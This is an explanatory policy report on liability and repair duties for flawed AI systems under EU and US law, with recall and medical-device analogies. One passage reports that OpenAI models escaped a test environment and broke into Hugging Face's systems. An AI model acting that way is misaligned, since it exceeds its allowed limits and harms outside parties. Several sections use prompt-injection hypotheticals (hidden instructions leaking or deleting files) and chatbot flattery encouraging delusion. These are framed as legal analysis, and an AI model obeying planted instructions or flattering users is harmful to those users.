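The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market earlier. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

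Software now counts as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Developer B's browser-only assistant is therefore covered here, although it would normally fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

Information is not a product, however, and B would probably argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old law, in a case about a newspaper tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the system that generates the advice. The new directive supports that reply by stating that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. It also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

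Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes B's assistant email private files to a stranger | Not for the leak itself, though data protection law may provide compensation |
| The instruction makes it delete family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| The instruction makes it delete the insurer's claim files | No, because the insurer is a company and the data is professional |
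| A chatbot encourages a delusion and the user becomes ill | Yes, if the psychological injury is medically recognised and a defect caused it |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants unfairly | No, they would have to use discrimination law |

The result in the first row is odd. A flaw that leaks private files is about as clear a security vulnerability as an AI assistant can have, yet the directive leaves it to other laws.

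### The manufacturer's control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence is reasonable for products that the manufacturer does not alter after sale, such as kettles, but it would excuse most harm from software updates, because any defect in an update arises later.

The defence therefore depends on whether the product was still within the "manufacturer's control". A product is within that control if the manufacturer can still supply updates, or if it authorises someone else to modify the product or add a component. During that time, the manufacturer loses the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive makes the manufacturer liable for damage that results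 from not supplying updates, although it doesn't require anyone to supply them.

A second defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test also now applies for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product. If researchers learn how to find a flaw during that period, the defence no longer covers it, even if it was undiscoverable at launch. Courts must consider the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

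A developer always controls a model it hosts. Open-weight models are a harder case, because the developer can publish a new version but cannot install it. The directive excuses a manufacturer when installation is beyond its control, such as when the owner ignores an update. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the insurer builds such a model into its claims app, the insurer, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. A company that releases weights for free to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially, and courts will have to decide where commercial activity begins.

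### Getting the evidence

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the manufacturer to compile new documents from its records. A claimant suing B might ask for B's test results on one version, or for every report B received about one flaw.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

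- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, which includes failing to keep legally required logs.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind such a defect typically causes. If the technology's complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The directive lists machine learning as an example of such technology, and a claimant need not explain how the model works internally. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

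### Which countries are ready

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, has since added Slovakia to the states that have finished. In late November it still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as not having finished.

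Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

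A directive binds governments rather than companies, so if a country is late in turning it into national law, someone hurt by a chatbot there must generally sue under the old law. Judges should still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft law would fill the gap by applying retroactively.

National laws also differ in ways that matter for AI. Covington (2025), in an update of August 2026, notes that Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, which most other countries with published drafts keep. The Dutch draft does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised, which could make it easier to sue in the Netherlands over a chatbot that encourages delusions. Finland and Sweden use softer wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

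### A known flaw left unfixed

Suppose B releases version 5 of its assistant in January 2027. In February the researcher reports a hidden instruction that deletes users' files. B confirms the flaw, schedules a repair for the next major release and tells nobody. In June a criminal uses the instruction to wipe a woman's family photographs, and she has no backup.

B has a weak defence under the directive, because the missing update was within its control and the February report shows that the flaw was discoverable. Neither the criminal's part in the damage nor B's terms of use can reduce B's liability to her. A court could have reduced her compensation if she had negligently ignored an available update, but users of a hosted assistant have nothing to install.

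She might recover only a few hundred euros, which is less than a lawyer would cost. The threat to B comes from group claims. If 20,000 users each lost €300, B would owe €6 million.

Harm from a chatbot's flattery is much harder to litigate, even when the developer has known about the flaw for months. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 in every million users would develop a delusional illness in a year anyway, and that a flattering chatbot raises this to 150. The flaw would be responsible for a third of the cases, so no single victim could show on these figures alone that it probably caused theirs. The statistics would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the usual rate.

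The directive's lower standard may not solve this, because a court could read "likely" to mean a probability above 50%. Individual conversations would help a claimant more. A log of the chatbot telling someone to stop taking medication, dated a week before they stopped, is far better evidence than any average.

### A fix that causes a new harm

Suppose B fine-tunes version 5 to stop it from giving dangerous advice about drugs. The repair works, but the new version no longer warns people that two common medicines are unsafe together. A user takes both and is hospitalized.

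B cannot argue that the defect arose after launch, because its own update introduced it. B would probably also fail to show that nobody could have discovered the problem, since the old version gave the warning and comparing old and new answers would have revealed that the new version omitted it. The number of people the update saved is no defence against this user's claim, although it might affect how much safety the public can expect.

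However, under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, whether that came earlier or later, so the old version's better answer is not enough to prove a defect. The claimant would have to show that people are entitled to expect an assistant like this one to warn them about these medicines. That should be easier if B advertised the assistant for health questions.

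If a government ordered the repair, B might rely on a defence for defects that result from complying with the law. The defence applies only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so an order to block dangerous advice would not normally excuse B for choosing a clumsy way to do it.

These rules could make a developer hesitate to release an urgent fix. But leaving the flaw in place also creates liability, for a danger the developer can be shown to have known about. Switching off the affected feature until the fix has been tested is often safer.

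### Fine-tuning that removes a safeguard

The insurer fine-tunes B's model on old claims so that it writes better letters. The training also unintentionally weakens the model's handling of people in crisis. The assistant then encourages a distressed customer to harm himself, and he does.

The customer can sue the insurer as a manufacturer on either of two grounds. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Anyone who presents a product under their own name also counts as its manufacturer, so if the assistant carries the insurer's brand, the customer may not need to argue that fine-tuning it was a substantial modification.

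B's position depends on how the insurer got access to the weights. If the insurer used a fine-tuning service that B sells, B authorised the modification, and the product probably stayed within B's control. The customer could then claim the whole amount from either company, leaving the two to argue about how to share it. If the insurer downloaded the weights and B had no part in the training, B can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. It is unclear whether a licence that permits anyone to modify the weights amounts to consent. Under the directive, merely making it technically possible to connect a component is not consent. This favours B, but a written permission goes further.

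A modifier can also escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product it didn't change. This defence would protect someone who replaced a car's brakes if the airbag later failed. It will rarely protect someone who fine-tunes a model, because a change to the weights can affect any answer. The modifier would need to run the same conversation through the original model and show that it fails in the same way.

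### When retraining makes a new product

If existing product safety rules set a test for whether a modification is substantial, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

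Applying those two conditions would probably give these results:

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B retrains its filter to block hidden instructions | No | It lowers a known risk and leaves the assistant's purpose alone |
| B fine-tunes the model to refuse nerve-agent questions | Probably not | The purpose is the same, unless the refusals create a new danger |
| B lets the assistant make bank payments | Probably | It adds a function and a new way to cause loss |
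| The insurer turns a general model into a medical adviser | Yes | The purpose is new and the risk is higher |
| B puts a newly trained model behind the same product name | Often | It depends on what the first risk assessment foresaw |

An AI system that keeps learning can also modify itself substantially without anyone releasing an update. The test does not consider how much computing the retraining used, so a small fine-tuning run may count as a substantial modification if it gives the model a new purpose, and a very large one may not if it only makes the model safer.

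A developer such as B could use the condition about foresight to its advantage by writing a first risk assessment that covers almost any retraining, then arguing that none of its later changes are substantial. This would gain B little on a product already under the new rules, because B is liable for its own updates anyway.

Whether an update counts as a substantial modification matters more for a model that B launched in November 2026, because that model stays under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies it. It was uncertain how those rules applied to software. If B adds bank payments in March 2027, the assistant becomes a new product under the new rules, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. If B only retrains its filter, someone hurt in 2028 may still have to rely on the old law.

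### Negligence, design and warnings in the United States

American claimants usually bring several kinds of claim at once. For negligence, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured them as a result. The developer's knowledge is central. B confirmed the file-deleting flaw in February and then did nothing for four months, which would be strong evidence of negligence. If a similar delay led to a physical injury, a jury in many states could add punitive damages for knowingly ignoring the danger. The woman who lost her photographs might recover less than she would in Europe, because claimants often cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence.

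To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In some states, they must instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An earlier version of a model could serve as the alternative design. OpenAI restored a less flattering version of GPT-4o about a day after it began withdrawing the flattering one, which makes it difficult to argue that no safer design was available.

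Many states also recognise a duty to warn after sale. In the formulation by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries courts often follow, a seller must warn if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on
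- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

The developer of a hosted model can message every user within hours, so it will seldom be able to argue that they were hard to reach, while the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy. American law generally imposes no duty to recall a product unless a regulator orders it.

### Repairs as evidence

A jury that hears about a repair may conclude that the product was faulty before. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars claimants from using later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Claimants can still use these measures for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes this.

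The rule protects only measures taken after the claimant's injury. If B retrained its filter in March, a person hurt in February could not use the retraining to prove a defect, but someone hurt in April by an unrepaired copy at a cloud host could. Many federal courts also admit a company's internal investigation of an accident, because an analysis is not a safety measure. California's equivalent rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, which matters because many AI companies can be sued there.

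The directive contains no such exclusion. European courts may consider recalls and other safety interventions, but neither a recall nor an update proves on its own that the earlier version was defective.

### What the chatbot cases have settled

The best-known American case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, including wrongful death. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) adds that the strict liability claim for defective design survived.

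Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the ruling treated the app as a product only so far as the defect lay in its design, and not in the ideas or expression within it. This distinction will be hard to apply to language models. A missing age check is plainly a design defect, but a tendency to agree with a suicidal teenager could count as design or expression, because it comes from training choices and reaches the teenager only as words.

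The judge also found that Google's alleged involvement supported the claim that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That theory would matter to any developer whose model other companies use. Google replied that it and Character.AI were entirely separate companies and that it had not designed or managed the app.

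*What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing American law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. The ruling is limited support for that conclusion, because at this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)), so no jury considered whether the design was defective or weighed the protections for teenagers that Character.AI announced around the time Garcia sued.

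Updates are more prominent in the suit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide in the year before his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation were proved, the earlier rules would be evidence that OpenAI knew of a safer design and had used it. Because the parents sued in a California state court, OpenAI may also be unable to exclude evidence of its later safety changes from the strict liability claims.

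### Whether liability rewards silence

Lawyers have a reason to discourage engineers from writing down flaws. A written record can prove that a developer knew about a flaw, and that knowledge can make the developer negligent for harm that would otherwise be an accident. OpenAI's frank public account of how it came to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, is useful both to other developers and to anyone suing OpenAI.

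A developer may expect to pay less by not recording a flaw if fixing it would prevent few injuries. Suppose an unfixed flaw will injure ten people, each with a claim worth €1 million, and each claim has a 30% chance of succeeding without a record of the flaw and a 60% chance with one. Without a record, the developer expects to pay €3 million. If recording the flaw leads to a fix that prevents eight of the injuries, the developer expects to pay €1.2 million plus the cost of the fix. If the fix prevents only three, it expects to pay €4.2 million plus that cost. On these invented figures, even a free fix has to prevent more than half of the injuries before recording the flaw saves the developer money.

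The objection is therefore strongest for flaws that are hard to fix, as many flaws in trained models are. But it assumes that a claimant's chances of winning depend heavily on what the developer knew, and they depend on it much less under no-fault liability. If the chance of winning without a record were 50% instead of 30%, the fix would need to prevent only about 17% of the injuries.

The EU's evidence rules also make it riskier to stay silent about a flaw. A company that withholds a record or fails to keep logs the law requires faces a presumption that its product was defective. Companies may try to route sensitive investigations through in-house lawyers, but Reed Smith warns that communications with them are not privileged in many member states. Outsiders also create records, and B cannot easily claim that it never knew about a flaw once a researcher has emailed B about it.

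Disclosure orders still leave a gap when a developer decides not to look for flaws. A court can order the developer to disclose the tests it ran, and even to compile them into a readable summary, but not to produce results of tests it never ran. A legal duty to test would do more to close this gap than any change to the evidence rules.

American law could also protect internal reviews that are done promptly. Rule 407 covers a repair but often not the analysis that led to it, although a good repair usually starts with a frank analysis. Extending the rule to these reviews would give developers less reason to stay silent. The rule should not protect the underlying facts, such as the date on which B first learned of a flaw, because a developer could then hide its delay by writing a review of it.

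### Proposals to change the rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination.

The withdrawal split the European Parliament in a debate on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and wants the new act to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

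The new directive already treats a defective chatbot much like a defective charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Her point about testing is stronger. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the victim was a company, so the directive would not have entitled it to compensation. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. Kokalari's reply does not address this, because fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims.

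The split does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, names the German centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law, in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation on product liability the same month. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive, defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether a hosted model qualifies. Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Unless the rest of the UK changes its law, a person harmed by a chatbot could have a claim in Northern Ireland but not elsewhere in the UK.

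Members of the US Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as its developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their models. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its known limits, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure.

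The RISE Act's condition directly addresses the worry that developers will stay silent, because a developer that did so would lose its protection. But patients and clients would be worse off, since they could sue only the professional. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring a published warning, but not for a flaw that neither she nor the developer had found.

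## Who should carry each duty

Liability rules mostly determine who pays after a flaw has hurt someone. Before that, somebody has to search for flaws, receive reports, warn others, fix the flaws and verify the fixes. More than one company could do most of these jobs, and each can usually argue plausibly that another should do them.

### Control, cost, knowledge and profit

Under the simplest principle, whoever controls the part that failed carries the duty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and assigns responsibility for each failure to whoever controls the layer where it occurred. Under this rule, an insurer is not responsible for model weights it can't change, even if a contract names it as the owner of its claims assistant.

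In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test, which places the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* explains that this is often the manufacturer, because it changes a design once, while users have to be careful every time. If a million customers each spent a minute a week checking documents for hidden instructions, they would spend almost 17,000 hours a week in total and would probably miss most of the instructions.

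The same essay argues that this usually reverses for deliberate misuse, because users can avoid their own malice without effort, while the designer has to outwit an intelligent opponent. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a lawsuit won't deter someone who wants to make a nerve agent. The duty to prevent such misuse has to go to the party that can do so most easily among those that will respond to a legal duty. For a hosted model, that is normally the developer.

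Calabresi's test can be hard to apply even when nobody means harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the think tank LawAI, gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions would have cost the least.

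If duties go to whoever best knows how a model is used, they often fall on the deployer or its customers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users best understand what they will do with a system, but may not know about failure modes found further up the supply chain. Many people also feel that whoever profits from a product should bear its costs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests the more practical approach of asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

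These principles can point to different parties:

| Case | Control | Lowest cost | Knowledge of the use | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction works on the insurer's assistant | B over the weights, the insurer over email | The insurer today, B in the long run | The insurer | B, the cloud host and the insurer |
| A brokerage's general-purpose chatbot gives unlawful investment advice | The developer over the weights, the brokerage over how staff use it | The brokerage | The brokerage | Both |
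| Someone uses a free downloaded model to plan an attack | The attacker | The developer, before release | The attacker | Possibly nobody |

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the brokerage case to argue against making model developers liable for securities violations, because a regulated firm already has compliance staff. That argument is persuasive for brokerages, but most deployers have no compliance staff.

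The principles conflict much less if each duty is assigned separately. In the hidden instruction case, the insurer should switch off email because it can do so in an afternoon, and B should retrain the filter because one repair then serves many customers. A cloud host can earn money on every request without being able to retrain the model, so profit is a poor guide to who should make a repair, though a better guide to who should pay for it.

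Sharing a duty can also encourage prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. But if B and the insurer share a duty, each may wait for the other to act. Each duty therefore needs one party that is responsible first and a backup that steps in if that party hasn't acted within a set number of days.

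### A duty to remove the flaw, or a duty to respond

A duty of result requires the developer to eliminate the flaw, while a duty of process requires it to confirm the report, reduce the danger and tell the right people within set times. Tort law has a similar choice between strict liability and negligence. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models.

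The case for a duty of process alone is that nobody should have to do the impossible. No developer has removed the underlying weakness to jailbreaks or hidden instructions from a large language model. A duty to remove it would put even the most careful developers in breach from the first day and give all developers a reason to define flaws narrowly. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* adds that liability for users' misuse could leave only the largest companies able to build AI. a16z has a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI companies, but small developers would find it harder than large ones to survive a penalty they could not avoid.

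Critics reply that process duties reward paperwork. A developer could acknowledge a report within a day, file a plan within a week and send monthly updates while the attack kept working. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that a measure nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight. Courts partly address this problem in negligence cases, where, as Lawfare explains, following a recognised standard is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. A regulator could likewise count a complete file in the developer's favour and still check whether the attack works.

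A better rule would combine the two: the developer must meet a measured target by a deadline or keep the dangerous feature off. B might have 14 days to show that reworded instructions succeed less than 1% of the time and that refusals of legitimate requests have not risen much. If B missed the target, it would not be in breach, but email would stay off. Without the limit on refusals, a filter that blocked everything would pass.

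The test has to be large enough to be fair. Suppose B's new filter lets through 0.5% of attacks, which meets the target. If passing required 300 tests without a failure, this filter would have only a 22% chance. With 2,000 tests and up to 12 failures allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time, while a filter that let through 1% of attacks would pass about 4% of the time.

A duty of result is fair for ordinary software bugs, because an engineer can usually find the faulty code and correct it. Flattery is the hardest case for the combined rule, because people disagree about where kindness becomes flattery and there may be no single feature to switch off. A duty to measure it, reduce it and publish the figures is probably the most a law could demand at first.

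### Vehicle recalls

American vehicle law (*49 USC 30120*) imposes a duty of result, requiring manufacturers to remedy safety defects free of charge. If a manufacturer chooses to repair a vehicle and does not do so adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price, less depreciation.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces this law, treats software and software updates as vehicle equipment. Its guidance, NHTSA (2016), suits trained models surprisingly well. The agency can find a defect from a component's record of failures without knowing the cause. The failures need not be a large percentage of the total, and they can include those caused by foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers do not have to build vehicles that "never fail", but not supplying secure updates can be a defect if it creates a safety risk.

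Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has tested this system with software that it controls as completely as a developer controls a hosted model. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars drove past stopped school buses. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses. An update in August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour and introduced what AI developers would call a regression. The software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

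Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after it finished the repair. It owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. The recall still created a public record of the software versions, the cause, the dates and 12 traffic citations, and users of hosted models rarely get a record that complete.

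That record also gave NHTSA something to check, and in November 2026 it opened a query into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The behaviour plainly had not stopped, but the update may have reduced it. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months, so most of the incidents could fall in a longer later period even if the rate had dropped. Outsiders supplied much of the evidence. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street.

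Waymo's trouble on freeways shows the value of restricting a product before repairing it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that seven Waymo cars entered lanes with active construction near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then issued another recall, for closed freeway lanes, while it was still developing the remedy. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. Under the same arrangement, B could be allowed to switch email back on when its tests pass, and a regulator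 could order it off again if the attacks return.

Two other recalls raised problems similar to those of patching models that other companies hold or build into their products. In 2025 Volvo released an urgent software update for 11,469 cars whose brakes could fail downhill. About a month later, roughly 1,000 still did not have it, according to NHTSA. Volvo knew which cars needed the update, but the developer of an open-weight model has no register of copies.

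The other case concerns loose hardware in battery packs from the supplier BorgWarner. Five companies that used the packs filed recalls before BorgWarner did, and BorgWarner filed almost four months after the first of them. Several of those companies had to expand their recalls repeatedly. If a model has a flaw, its developer should tell all its business customers at once so that they don't have to discover it one by one. Avride, which makes a self-driving system, filed a recall for its own software in August 2026, according to NHTSA (2026).

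Some of the vehicle system would not transfer to general-purpose models. A car has one main task, and the law specifies what it must do at a school bus. Police officers and school cameras can detect violations, but nobody issues a citation when a chatbot encourages a delusion. Having to give refunds would do little to deter the maker of a free chatbot, and could not deter Waymo, which owned its own cars. NHTSA's authority covers accidents, injuries and deaths, so the same authority over models would not cover leaked files or biased hiring.

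### Change plans for medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. That process suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

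Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a manufacturer's plan for changes should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. A change outside the plan may need a new submission, and the manufacturer cannot use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

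Suppose a program finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in 2,000 test scans and raises false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy ones. The manufacturer and the FDA have then agreed on what counts as safe before an update is urgently needed.

The same idea would suit routine fixes to a model's safeguards. B could agree in advance that it may release a retrained filter on the day the filter passes set tests for attacks and wrongful refusals. This would reduce B's temptation to delay an urgent fix for legal reasons. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system does not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned it in its first assessment. But most developers of high-risk systems will carry out that assessment themselves, whereas an FDA reviewer can reject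 a plan that is too broad.

A change plan for a whole general-purpose model would be much less useful. The brain-scan program has one purpose, and doctors can agree on the right answers for its test scans. No comparable set of tests covers everything people ask a chatbot. A plan also can't contain tests for flaws nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its update to GPT-4o, so the update would probably have passed a change plan written at the time.

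Deployers may therefore have more use for change plans than developers do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the developer and deployer of a single-purpose system often build it together and can foresee its harms. The insurer's claims assistant is close to a single-purpose system, so the insurer could list the claims it must handle correctly and accept a new version of B's model only if the assistant still handled them correctly.

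### What contracts and the AI Act assign now

Developers' standard terms typically limit what a deployer can recover from the developer and let the developer change the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users have no practical control. A contract between B and the insurer can't settle what either owes an injured customer, because the customer never signed it.

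The EU's new product liability rules do not cover purely financial losses, so these can easily fall on the customer. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses themselves, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank has a fair point, because customers can keep a password private with little effort. But they cannot inspect or repair the agent, and the arrangement leaves out the developer, which can do both.

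The AI Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on them, and deployers. Model providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models. When the high-risk rules take effect, the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. Deployers will have to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties.

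For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if its further training used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The insurer's fine-tuning would fall far below that threshold. The threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not perform, but computing power is a poor measure of danger, since someone can remove a model's safeguards for tens of dollars.

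The Act does more to get information passed along the chain than to get flaws fixed. It does not give the insurer a right to a fix from B by a particular date. A large insurer could write a deadline into its contract, along with notice of changes and time to test a new version, but a small one would have to accept B's standard terms. Governments could help by demanding the same protections when they buy AI products, because a developer that has written them into a ministry's contract can easily offer them to everyone else.

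### What small companies can manage

A ten-person company that builds a booking assistant for dentists can't hire experts to spend weeks attacking the model. It can record which model and version it uses, publish an address for reports, and make sure someone can switch off each tool at short notice. It can also keep 50 conversations from its own business and rerun them after each update. If all 50 go well, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%, but it will usually notice if an update has broken the product.

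A small developer that releases its own fine-tuned model has more duties, because nobody upstream is responsible for what it changed. It should repeat the original model's safety tests and advertise only the uses it has tested. It can also ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help with a report it can't handle. But small size shouldn't excuse a developer from every duty. Five people can release a model that helps someone make a pathogen, so duties should grow with the model's danger and number of users as well as the developer's revenue.

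When a company won't carry out its duties, only a government can compel it to. In Europe, the AI Office gained powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, the Commission began asking developers about their safety practices, as Risto Uuk told Jahangir. Governments should mostly serve as a backup, since developers and deployers can act faster and know the products better.

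The table applies the same reasoning to each duty. It separates temporary measures from lasting repairs, because different companies can often make them soonest.

| Duty | Proposed holder | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flaws | The developer for the model, the deployer for its own product, and independent evaluators for the most capable models | Developers have the weights and logs, and deployers know the use | What a developer finds can become evidence against it in court |
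| Receive reports | The developer, then a coordinator if it does not reply | The developer can check its logs and reproduce the flaw | The developer can ignore or downgrade an unwelcome report |
| Warn others | The developer for its customers, the deployer for its users, and a coordinator for rival developers | Each knows whom to contact | Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely |
| Contain the danger | Whoever can act soonest, often the deployer or cloud host | Switching off a feature can take minutes | A deployer loses business because of someone else's flaw |
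| Make a lasting fix | The developer, with hosts installing it; for an altered copy, whoever altered it | Only someone with the weights can change them | Nobody can fully remove some flaws, and small companies may lack the skill |
| Verify the fix | The developer and the finder for routine fixes, and an independent evaluator or government body for the most dangerous flaws | The company that made a fix has an interest in passing it | Independent evaluators are few, and some depend on money from the industry |
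| Pay for harm | The company that supplied the product to the victim, which can then recover from the developer according to who controlled the failure | A victim needs one company to claim from, and that company chose to sell the product | A small company could go bankrupt before it recovers anything |
| Compel a company that refuses | Government | Nobody else can order a repair or withdrawal | Officials may act on weak evidence or for political reasons |
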